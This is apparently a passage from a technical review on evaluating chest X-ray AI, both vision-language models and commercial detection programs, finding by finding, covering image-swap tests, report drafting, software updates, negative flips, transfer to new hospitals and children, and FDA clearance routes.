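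Even if the SIIM-ACR probes detect air, correcting the output wouldn't produce a good detector. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a sensitivity of about one third at 90% specificity.

The first-word scores are more informative about the two better models. Lingshu's AUC is only 0.046 above MedGemma's. If Lingshu's scores followed bell curves, its sensitivity would be roughly 40% at MedGemma's false alarm rate of 5%. Much of the gap between Lingshu's 67% sensitivity and MedGemma's 38% therefore comes from how readily each model answers "yes". If 1% of a hospital's X-rays showed a pneumothorax, there would be 10 cases in 1,000 images. Lingshu would detect about 7 of them and raise about 136 false alarms, while MedGemma would detect about 4 and raise about 50. Accuracy would be useless at that prevalence, because a model that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate.

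### Current commercial models

Kale and Bajwa tested open models, most of them small, by asking whether a finding was present. Larger commercial models detect pneumothorax but miss many cases. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested three of them on 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without (*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, 2026). The table also includes two versions of the team's own small model, MedScope.

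| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% | 84% |
| MedScope-4B | 0% | 100% |
| MedScope-4B-N | 75% | 91% |

With 300 positives, each sensitivity is accurate to within about 6 percentage points, not counting any variation between runs, which the team didn't measure. At least one radiologist had marked the pneumothorax on every positive image, so the set probably leaves out some of the faintest cases.

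MedScope-4B also had a good average that hid a total failure, in this case on pneumothorax. On the team's main test, which mixed X-rays with scans and colonoscopy images, it was correct on 85% of images with a lesion, about as many as the commercial models. But the test included no questions about pneumothorax on images that showed one. The first stage of training had included only four pneumothorax images, and the correct answer to most questions about pneumothorax had been "absent". After the team added more pneumothorax images to the training data, MedScope-4B-N detected 75% of pneumothoraces.

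Tests of other commercial models also found low sensitivity. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Koç, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 X-rays and concluded that the models could not be relied on to rule out pneumothorax. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, ChatGPT-5 classified 30–50% of children's pneumothoraces as normal, whichever side of the chest they were on.

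### Answering without the image

A correct answer may not depend on the X-ray. If the answer to most of a test's questions about edema is "yes", a model can score well on them by always answering "yes". Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. They kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient.

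A same-label swap replaces the X-ray with one that has the same label for the finding in question, so a correct answer should stay the same. An opposite-label swap uses an X-ray with the opposite label, so a correct answer should change. The team also asked a language model the questions without giving it an image. The accuracies below cover all the questions, but the swap results cover only those about whether a finding is present.

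| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers kept after same-label swap | Correct answers changed after opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, question only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |

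The model given no images beat two models that were given them. On 452 questions for which every X-ray showed the finding, it scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma-4-26B. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed about as many answers when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so its answers didn't depend on whether the finding was present either.

The sum of the two swap percentages minus 100 measures how well the answers follow the label. It is about 31 for Gemma-4-26B, 1 for Mistral and zero for any model that ignores the image. It equals Youden's index on the replacement X-rays, so a low value can also mean that a model uses the image but often misreads it. Gemma's 53.6% therefore doesn't mean that it ignored the image the other 46.4% of the time.

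How much the models relied on the image also varied by finding. The three multimodal models at the top of the table and an image-only classifier changed 67–92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2–6%.

A blank image is too easy a control. Gurram and colleagues showed nine commercial models a plain grey image, and none reported a finding. They then digitally erased lesions from 219 medical images of several kinds, and the models still reported the finding on 41–62% of them. Specialists checked 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding on 16, so some erasures were incomplete. On the other 20, the models reported it 43% of the time.

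Lotfinia and colleagues instead covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18–34% of the correct answers from the top three models. But it also changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's, because signs elsewhere on the image can reveal a finding. Swaps are easier to interpret and need only a label for each image.

### Findings in drafted reports

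Drafting a report differs from answering a question because the model must select which findings to mention. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* tested report drafting on 478 emergency patients who had a CT the same day. Software extracted the findings from reports written by radiologists and by five models, including AIRead, a commercial product. The table shows the sensitivity of three of the models, with CT as the reference standard.

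| Finding (patients with it on CT) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (9) | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 43% | 68% | 72% | 21% |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 21% | 37% | 27% | 1% |
| Cardiomegaly (75) | 21% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Lung opacity (257) | 61% | 78% | 77% | 16% |

The most striking case is Lingshu, which detected 67% of pneumothoraces when Kale and Bajwa asked it directly. If it were equally sensitive when drafting reports, it would miss nine out of nine less than once in 20,000 tests. The patients, the reference standard and possibly the model version also differed, so the change of task may not fully explain the gap. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a model that detects a finding when asked will also mention it in a report.

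The models have a similar problem with nodules. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six models on 154 X-rays with a nodule and 93 without. Five received a general request for a concise report, and the sixth no text prompt. The best sensitivity was 27%, although the nodules averaged 17 mm across.

The AIRead study is the strongest evidence for products that draft reports. Three radiologists who didn't know the source of each report judged 84.5% of AIRead's drafts acceptable with at most minor changes, compared with 74.3% of the reports written by radiologists. But AIRead produced more false alarms, with a specificity for lung opacity of 71% against the radiologists' 85%. One of the study's authors works for AIRead's maker. The radiologists' low sensitivity for cardiomegaly may be partly due to their habit of leaving out minor findings, since their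 median report was five words long.

The same readers rated the language clear more often in Lingshu's drafts than in MedGemma's (88% against 70%), but Lingshu's drafts had more unacceptable, clinically significant errors (43% against 17%).

### A test recipe

The evaluator first collects equal numbers of positive and negative images for each finding, with a reference standard suited to that finding. The negatives should include lookalikes, such as skin folds for pneumothorax. The results for each finding should list the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers, refusals and unclear replies. Leaving out refusals can inflate a model's accuracy. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong, the accuracy of the model without images fell from 55.3% to 49.8%.

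To compare two models, the evaluator counts the positives that only one of them detected. If the old model alone detected b of m positives and the new one alone detected c, the loss in sensitivity and its standard error are

loss = (b − c) / m

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

Suppose there are 200 pneumothoraces. The old model detects 30 that the new one misses, and the new one detects 10 that the old one misses. The new model's sensitivity is then 10 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points. The same calculation on the X-rays without pneumothorax gives the change in specificity.

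The next test replaces each question's X-ray, once with an X-ray that has the same label and once with one that has the opposite label. The replacements are matched for view and, where possible, for devices such as drains. The results need a separate row for each finding, because a model may depend on the image for consolidation but not for atelectasis. Running the questions without an image shows how well the wording alone can predict the answers.

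The evaluator then repeats the test with several wordings, including the exact prompt that the hospital will use. Frontier models on the PSF-Med Leaderboard (2026) changed their answer on 8.4% of 24,336 pairs of questions. The evaluator should report sensitivity and specificity for each wording, since a prompt that elicits more "yes" answers may increase both true and false positives. Choosing the best wording requires images that are not used in the final test. Commercial models may also give different answers to the same prompt between runs, so the evaluator should run each prompt more than once.

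For drafted reports, a radiologist compares each draft with the reference and places every finding in one of six categories:

| Draft | Finding present | Finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms it | Detected | Invented |
| Denies it | Wrongly ruled out | Correctly ruled out |
| Doesn't mention it | Omitted | Correctly left out |

Both "wrongly ruled out" and "omitted" count as misses, but they should have separate totals because an explicit denial may discourage a doctor from looking again. Hedged statements, like uncertain labels, need a scoring rule chosen in advance. A finding reported on the wrong side counts as one omission and one invention.

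Drafts can also contain invented statements that aren't findings, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the model never received. In the emergency study, these appeared in 0.3% of AIRead's drafts and 5–17% of the other models' drafts. They need a separate count, because a draft can have every finding right and still include an invented claim that an effusion has shrunk since last week.

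## Reading the evidence on commercial products, updates and new sites

A hospital that buys a chest X-ray program usually can't retrain it or see its training data, so it relies on published tests. The most useful tests report results for each finding separately and give the number of cases used to calculate each percentage.

### One product, seven findings, four hospitals

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a program from the Istanbul company HeviAI, in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*. The 940 adult patients came from three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. All had a CT scan within two days of the X-ray for findings that change quickly, such as pneumothorax and effusion, and within 14 days for the others.

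At each hospital, a thoracic radiologist and at least one trainee used the CT to determine which findings were present, then judged which of them were visible on the X-ray. Only visible findings counted as positive, and an alert counted as correct only if the program's box marked the right place. The team had only the program's yes-or-no outputs at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50, so it couldn't calculate AUCs or try other thresholds.

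| Finding | Detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 29 of 32 | 91% (76–97) | 98% | 58% | 2.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 19 of 21 | 90% (71–97) | 98% | 48% | 2.2 |
| Pleural effusion | 166 of 197 | 84% (79–89) | 87% | 63% | 10.5 |
| Nodule or mass | 70 of 91 | 77% (67–84) | 89% | 43% | 9.7 |
| Consolidation or opacity | 133 of 172 | 77% (71–83) | 82% | 49% | 15.0 |
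| Edema | 31 of 42 | 74% (59–85) | 95% | 43% | 4.4 |
| Atelectasis | 92 of 143 | 64% (56–72) | 91% | 56% | 7.8 |

Over all seven findings, the program detected 77% of the abnormalities, but its sensitivity for single findings ranged from 64% to 91%. The order of the top three is uncertain because, with only 21 pneumothoraces, the true sensitivity for pneumothorax could be well below the 84% measured for effusion. Sensitivity is clearly lower for atelectasis than for effusion, since both findings have many cases and their confidence intervals are far apart.

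The program also raised 487 false alarms, about one for every two X-rays. Some may have identified real disease, because the study counted alerts as false when only the CT showed the abnormality, and it put every nodule under 6 mm in that group. The predictive values would probably be lower in routine use, because doctors had ordered a CT for all these patients and many were ill. Pneumothorax was present in 2.2% of the patients. At a prevalence of 0.5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 17% of pneumothorax alerts would be correct.

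The results varied between hospitals, especially for consolidation, with sensitivities from 43% to 86% and positive predictive values from 7% to 72%. The published ranges imply that the lowest values all come from the Istanbul hospital, where the program detected 6 of 14 consolidations and raised about 77 false alarms on 299 X-rays. This hospital had less than a third of the study's patients but more than half of its false alarms for consolidation. Low prevalence explains part of the poor predictive value there, but not the false alarm rate of 27%.

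Seventeen of the 21 pneumothorax cases came from one hospital, in Izmir. The Istanbul hospital had none and the Ankara hospital had one, so the 90% sensitivity mostly reflects the program's performance in Izmir. Basar and colleagues call their comparisons between hospitals exploratory, and at least one of the p-values must be wrong. They report p < 0.001 for a difference in pneumothorax sensitivity, although the program detected 15 of 17 cases in Izmir and all four elsewhere.

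### Small findings and crowded images

An earlier Danish study shows how much such results depend on the images. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) describes a test of four commercial programs on 2,040 consecutive X-rays from four hospitals. The patients' median age was 72, and many had several abnormalities at once. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* names the programs as Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgencies, ChestEye and AI-Rad Companion. The table gives the range across the four programs, where airspace disease covers consolidation and similar shadowing, for example from pneumonia or edema.

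| Finding (cases) | Sensitivity | Specificity, images with no more than one finding | Specificity, images with four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease (393) | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax (78) | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion (365) | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

About a quarter of the images without airspace disease had four or more other findings. At worst, a program wrongly flagged airspace disease on 73% of these images. A clinic with healthier patients would therefore measure a much higher specificity with the same program and threshold.

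Sensitivity also varied with the size of the finding. It was 81–100% for large findings, but 33–61% for vague airspace disease and 9–94% for small pneumothoraces and effusions. A buyer who saw only a program's overall sensitivity for pneumothorax wouldn't know whether it could detect small ones.

The radiologists' original reports were more precise. When the radiologists reported a pneumothorax, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 56–86% for the programs. All four programs mistook the same skin fold for a pneumothorax. The radiologists had an advantage because they could consult side views, earlier images and the patient's history. One program didn't assess effusion on AP images, which hospitals often take of patients too ill to stand, so the lack of an effusion alert on those images is not evidence that the patient has no effusion.

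These versions are several years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Overall scores for products with many findings

Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a widely studied Korean program, on 500 X-rays from a clinic in Rome. Overall, its sensitivity was 96.9% and its specificity was 63.9%. Two radiologists with less than a year's experience read the same images without the program.

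| Finding | Program: sensitivity | Program: specificity | Radiologists: sensitivity (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All findings** | **96.9%** | **63.9%** | **80.6%, 82.9%** |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 98.8% | 93.8%, 87.5% |
| Cardiomegaly | 97.4% | 99.3% | 100%, 86.8% |
| Fibrosis | 96.6% | 92.6% | 69.0%, 48.3% |
| Nodule | 96.2% | 82.8% | 61.5%, 84.6% |
| Pleural effusion | 95.9% | 98.4% | 93.2%, 86.3% |
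| Consolidation | 92.9% | 93.2% | 68.5%, 92.9% |
| Calcification | 87.5% | 96.0% | 93.8%, 25.0% |
| Atelectasis | 86.0% | 95.5% | 70.2%, 78.9% |
| Mediastinal widening | 77.8% | 99.9% | 100%, 66.7% |

The overall specificity is lower than that for any single finding, probably because an image counted as a false alarm if the program wrongly flagged anything on it. Multiplying the nine specificities, as if the false alarms were independent, gives 63%, almost exactly the reported figure. Nodules lower the product the most. Without them it would be 76%, so a clinic bothered by false alarms could start by raising the nodule threshold without changing the one for pneumothorax.

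The sensitivities are probably too high, because the senior radiologist who set the reference standard also used the program. The pneumothorax percentages suggest that there were only 16 positive cases. If so, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 17%.

Accuracy can be even more misleading than overall specificity. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (Gobira, Moreira do Amaral and colleagues, 2025) tested ChestEye on 1,470 patients in São Paulo, nearly all outpatients. For an enlarged heart, ChestEye was 93% accurate but detected only 29 of 116 cases. A program that never reported an enlarged heart would have been 92% accurate. For linear atelectasis (thin bands of collapsed lung), ChestEye detected 2 of 15 cases, and its accuracy of 98.8% was slightly below the 99.0% it would have scored by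 never reporting the finding. Its perfect result for pneumothorax came from a single patient.

Software extracted the labels in that study from the radiologists' reports, so reporting habits may explain some of the disagreement about heart size. But they are unlikely to explain why the AI also missed 29 of 65 reported nodules.

The widest test covers X-Raydar, which is open-source rather than commercial and scores 37 findings. In *Development and validation of open-source deep neural networks*, Cid, Macpherson and colleagues compared it with the radiologists who wrote the original reports, using 1,427 images labelled by expert radiologists. Its balanced accuracy was significantly higher than the radiologists' on 27 findings, non-inferior on nine and inferior on one. Publishing these counts alongside the mean is good practice.

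The average improvement was 13.3% across all findings but 5.6% across the critical ones. Much of the difference may be because the radiologists tended to leave minor findings out of their reports. The improvement on critical findings also had a standard deviation of 13.2%, so performance may have fallen on some of them.

### Where the programs helped

A program with many false alarms can still help a radiologist who checks its output. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* reports how sensitive radiologists were with and without a program that detects four findings:

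| Finding | Program alone | Radiologists without it | Radiologists with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 100% (80 of 80) | 79.2% | 96.5% |
| Pneumonia | 88.7% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Nodule | 82.5% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 87.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% |

The radiologists' specificity didn't fall. The program helped them greatly with pneumothorax but hardly at all with effusion, which they already detected well. The program detected far more nodules on its own than the radiologists did with its help, so they apparently dismissed many correct alerts.

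The benefit also depends on the reader. In Rome, the program raised the first young radiologist's sensitivity for nodules from 61.5% to 100% but lowered specificity from 95.8% to 85.4%. The second radiologist's results for nodules barely changed. Giuliani and colleagues found that the young radiologists had accepted some of the program's false alarms without reviewing them critically.

Routine care also provides evidence that these programs can help find cancers. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, describes a study at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Software analysed 494,688 X-rays taken for any reason, including injuries. Radiologists reviewed the images, an outside panel also reviewed those the software had flagged, and 4,288 examinations led to follow-up. Doctors found 209 unsuspected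 cancers, or about one for every 20 examinations followed up. Of the 189 patients with usable data, 45.5% were too young or too old for the Czech screening programme, which covers ages 55 to 75.

These are real cancers in patients who might otherwise have waited longer for a diagnosis. But the study doesn't show how many of these cancers radiologists would have found without the software, or how many others the software and radiologists both missed. The extra panel may also have helped find them. The presenter is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech company that makes chest X-ray software.

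A randomised trial in England tested a more limited use, in which software moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. According to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, the trial covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the time to diagnosis did not differ significantly, at 44 days with the software and 46 without. Waits for CT scans and clinic appointments were the main bottleneck.

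In 53 of the cancer patients, the software flagged the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist's report did not. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the radiologist also reported an abnormality. Acting on those flags might have shortened the wait. However, "abnormal" doesn't specify a finding, and on some of these images the software could have flagged an old scar rather than the tumour. A breakdown by finding and location would show how many of the 53 flags were for the cancer.

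### New versions and old thresholds

Test results apply only to the version of the program that was tested. Developers release new versions often, usually under the same name, and an update can change the scores so much that the old threshold no longer gives the same sensitivity and specificity.

The clearest evidence comes from tuberculosis screening, where clinics order a laboratory test for people whose X-rays score above a threshold. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Lunit's program on X-rays of 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had tested positive. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compares two versions each of qXR and CAD4TB on 12,890 X-rays from Bangladesh. Each row of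 the table uses one fixed threshold. Some of the qXR and CAD4TB figures are estimates from the published results.

| Program (versions) | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR (3.1.0.0 to 3.9.0.1) | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.217 | 90.4% to 96.4% | 45.8% to 23.1% |
| qXR (2 to 3) | 0.872 to 0.906 | 50 | 93.0% to 92.5% | about 61% to 70% |
| CAD4TB (6 to 7) | 0.823 to 0.903 | 45 | near 100% to about 91% | about 25% to 70% |

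All three updates raised the AUC but had very different effects at the old threshold. Lunit's new version gave higher scores, so a clinic that kept its threshold would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis and sent 553 more healthy people for testing. CAD4TB's new version gave lower scores on average. A clinic that kept a threshold of 45 would have avoided many tests but missed about one case in eleven, up from almost none. With qXR, the old threshold still worked well.

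Resetting the threshold solved Lunit's problem but removed most of the apparent progress. At a new threshold of 0.480, the new version had the same 90.4% sensitivity as the old one, and its specificity of 43.2% was not significantly different from the old 45.8%. The gain in AUC came mainly from the part of the curve where sensitivity is between 25% and 75%, which is too low for screening. The gain also varied between groups, with the AUC rising from 0.63 to 0.72 among men aged 55 or over with previous tuberculosis but going from 0.80 to 0.79 among women.

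These comparisons cover only tuberculosis, and the evidence is less direct for products that report many findings. The Rome study used Lunit version 3.1.1.0 and a German study of children used version 3.1.4.4, but their patients and reference standards also differed, so comparing the results can't show what the update changed. Qiu's test of research models is a better clue because it used the same images for both networks. When a newer network replaced the older one, the mean AUC rose but the AUC for hernia fell, although chance could explain that drop. An update could also raise the scores for nodules and lower those for pneumothorax, and a single threshold change wouldn't correct both.

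### Negative flips

Even if an update leaves the sensitivity for a finding unchanged, it may miss different patients. At 90.4% sensitivity, both Lunit versions detected 253 of the 280 people with tuberculosis and missed 27. Both could have missed the same 27 people, or the new version could have missed 27 people whom the old one detected.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

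NFR = (images the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all images)

Two networks of the same type, trained on the same everyday photographs and differing only in their random starting state, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images. If each network alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of all images without changing overall accuracy.

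For a chest X-ray program, the count has to be separate for each finding and for positive and negative images. Suppose a hospital runs two versions on the same 10,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a pneumothorax:

| | New version flags it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged it | 79 | 6 |
| Old version missed it | 9 | 6 |

Sensitivity rises from 85% to 88%. Suppose also that, on the 9,900 images without a pneumothorax, the new version drops 80 old false alarms and adds 60 new ones. Specificity then improves too, but six patients lose a correct alert. The NFR over all images is 66/10,000, or 0.66%, and most of it comes from the new false alarms. The rate among the 100 images with a pneumothorax is more informative. The new version misses 6 that the old one caught, or 6%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 12%.

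Negative flips aren't always a reason to reject an update. In this example the new version misses three fewer patients overall, and a missed pneumothorax is no worse for the patient just because the old version would have caught it. But flips can show that an update made the program less useful while raising its sensitivity, as it would if the six lost cases were small pneumothoraces without a chest drain and the nine gained cases already had drains. Radiologists may also have learned to rely on the program for certain kinds of cases, and they wouldn't know that it had stopped detecting them.

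An evaluator can find the cause of the flips by adjusting the new version's threshold until its false alarm rate for the finding matches the old version's, then counting the flips again. Flips that disappear came from a shift in the scores, while those that remain reflect a change in how the program ranks the images. A radiologist should look at the remaining ones for a common feature.

Developers can also reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. This reduced the negative flip rate (NFR) from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The experiment used photographs, so the size of the benefit for X-ray findings is uncertain. The method could also preserve shortcuts. If the old model detected a pneumothorax by its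 drain, that output counts as correct and gets the extra weight.

### Moving to another hospital

A new hospital can disturb a program in the same way as an update, because the X-ray machines, the patients and the way doctors use X-rays all change even though the program does not. The Brazilian program LuAna, a partnership with the country's Ministry of Health rather than a commercial product, is an example of how this can affect individual findings. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) lists LuAna's results on the developers' own validation data and on an outside set of 1,092 X-rays.

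| Finding | AUC, internal to external | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.77 to 0.81 | 88% to 55% | 49% to 87% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 to 0.95 | 92% to 80% | 70% to 92% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.84 to 0.95 | 86% to 84% | 67% to 90% |
| Lung opacity | 0.78 to 0.91 | 89% to 90% | 50% to 72% |
| Consolidation | 0.78 to 0.92 | 84% to 95% | 57% to 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.90 to 0.96 | 81% to 100% | 85% to 79% |
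| **Mean** | **0.83 to 0.92** | **87% to 84%** | **63% to 82%** |

The AUC rose for every finding, and the mean rose by 0.09. But the program missed 45% of atelectasis cases, up from 12%. Specificity for atelectasis rose sharply, so the scores were probably lower on the outside images and fewer reached the threshold. A lower threshold for atelectasis might restore most of the lost sensitivity. Pneumothorax scores seem to have shifted the other way, with more detections and more false alarms. The protocol locks the model and its thresholds during a trial in nine Brazilian cities, so the results will at least all come from one version.

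The higher AUCs don't prove that the program works better elsewhere, because the outside images may have had more obvious abnormalities or more accurate labels. X-Raydar's mean AUC fell instead, from 0.919 on images from its own UK hospitals to 0.842 on MIMIC-CXR. The standard deviation of the AUCs across findings rose from 0.039 to 0.074, so the losses must have been uneven. Software had labelled both sets of images, and differences in labelling may explain part of the decline.

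Results for pneumothorax alone can also vary between studies. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports 94% sensitivity and 92% specificity for an Annalise product that prioritises X-rays with a pneumothorax. In the Danish study, another Annalise product was among the four with at least 96% specificity for pneumothorax, even on images with many other findings. The false alarm rate was therefore at least twice as high in the first study (8% against at most 4%), though the two products may use different thresholds.

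An evaluator can compare hospitals finding by finding, much like versions, but the patients are different, so there are no flips to count. The uncertainty is also larger. If p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities at the two hospitals, measured on m₁ and m₂ positives,

SE of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/m₂)

If each hospital has 100 positive cases and sensitivity is 85% at both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity is ±10 percentage points. In the example of two versions tested on the same 100 pneumothoraces, it is about ±8 points.

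Negative cases are plentiful, so a change in specificity will usually show up before a change in sensitivity. If sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions while the AUC holds steady, the problem is likely the threshold. If the AUC falls, the program may be ranking images badly, or the cases may be harder. Having radiologists read the same images without the program helps distinguish these two explanations, because harder cases should lower their sensitivity too.

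### Using an adult program on children

Children are an extreme case of a new patient group, because their anatomy differs and several findings are rare. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany. The program has European approval only for people aged 14 and over. At the adult threshold of 15 out of 100, it had an AUC of 0.94 for detecting any relevant abnormality, with 87.5% sensitivity and 82.3% specificity. The results for single findings were much less even:

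| Finding | Detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 122 of 144 | 119 | 51% |
| Cardiomegaly | 53 of 72 | 74 | 42% |
| Pleural effusion | 18 of 27 | 14 | 56% |
| Atelectasis | 10 of 24 | 16 | 38% |
| Nodule | 8 of 9 | 61 | 12% |
| Mediastinal widening | 6 of 6 | 71 | 8% |
| Pneumothorax | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the thymus caused some of the errors. This gland sits in front of the heart and is large in young children, so on an X-ray it can resemble an enlarged heart or a widened mediastinum. The age results fit this explanation. Specificity was 74% in children aged 2 to 6 and 90% in those aged 7 to 14, while sensitivity was similar in both groups.

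The threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity in these children was 44.5, three times the adult value. It would have spared about 76 children a false alarm but missed an abnormality in 15 more. The real trade-off may be slightly worse, because the team chose and tested the threshold on the same children.

A single higher threshold also doesn't suit the errors in the table. It would reduce the many false alarms for nodules and mediastinal widening, but the program already missed more than half of the atelectasis cases and a third of the effusions, and a higher threshold can only add to those misses. The team therefore also calculated a threshold for each finding, although the one for pneumothorax would depend on two children.

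## What regulators ask for on each finding

Before a company can sell a chest X-ray program, a regulator or an approved assessor has to accept its evidence. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the rules tie that evidence to the product's stated purpose, but none sets a minimum number of positive cases for each finding. Some companies have published results for every finding they name, while others have been cleared with results for whole regions of the chest.

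### Three American routes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats most of these programs as moderate-risk devices. The company files a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the law, to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The route depends on what the software does:

| Route (regulation) | What the software does | Example |
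|---|---|---|
| Triage (21 CFR 892.2080) | Flags an image so that a specialist can read it sooner, without marking a location | CXRDetectAI |
| Detection (21 CFR 892.2070) | Marks suspicious regions for a doctor who is reading the image | Chest-CAD, ChestView US, qXR-Detect |
| Detection and diagnosis (21 CFR 892.2090) | Marks regions and also assesses how likely disease is | Saige-Dx, a mammography program that the FDA (2026) cleared in June |

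The rules for detection software appear in a copy of Chest-CAD's 2021 clearance published by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. The manufacturer must show that doctors read images better with the program than without it. The test set must include "a sufficient number of cases from important cohorts", such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance in each. A reviewer could treat pneumothorax as one of these cohorts, but the rule doesn't require it.

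The predicate device doesn't fill this gap, because it need not detect the same findings as the new one. Chest-CAD marks suspicious regions anywhere in the chest, but its predicate detected only lung nodules of 9 to 30 mm on digitised film. ChestView US marks nodules, consolidation and abnormalities around the lungs, while its predicate, Aorta-CAD, detects a calcified or widened aorta. The FDA (2025) accepted ChestView US and Aorta-CAD as equivalent because both help doctors by marking regions on a chest X-ray.

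Each clearance includes an indications-for-use statement, which defines what the company may claim. For CXRDetectAI, it names pleural effusion and pneumothorax. For qXR-Detect, it lists six categories: lung, pleura, bone, hardware, "other", and a group for the heart, the mediastinum and the hila (where the airways and vessels enter the lungs). The manufacturer's announcement, *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026), counts each category as an indication. The "lung" category alone covers nodules, consolidation, atelectasis and much else, though a buyer could easily take six indications to mean six findings.

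### What three summaries disclose

The FDA publishes a summary of each 510(k), usually written by the company. The table shows how well three programs performed without a doctor's help, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures come from NEUROCAREAI's *510(k) Summary of CXRDetectAI* (2026) and from the summaries attached to the FDA's letters on ChestView US and qXR-Detect (FDA, 2026).

| Product | Finding or group | Positive cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
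|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRDetectAI | Pneumothorax | 190 | 0.979 (0.968–0.989) | 97.4% (94.0–99.1) | 96.8% (95.1–98.0) |
| CXRDetectAI | Pleural effusion | 247 | 0.982 (0.975–0.988) | 96.4% (93.2–98.3) | 93.8% (91.5–95.6) |
| ChestView US | Pleural space abnormality | Not given | 0.973 (0.970–0.975) | 89.2% (87.0–91.1) | 96.5% (95.8–97.1) |
| ChestView US | Consolidation | Not given | 0.952 (0.947–0.957) | 85.3% (82.2–87.9) | 94.6% (93.8–95.2) |
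| ChestView US | Nodule | Not given | 0.930 (0.921–0.938) | 82.9% (80.1–86.0) | 95.6% (94.8–96.3) |
| ChestView US | Mediastinum or hila | Not given | 0.922 (0.910–0.934) | 79.3% (73.9–83.2) | 97.5% (97.1–98.0) |
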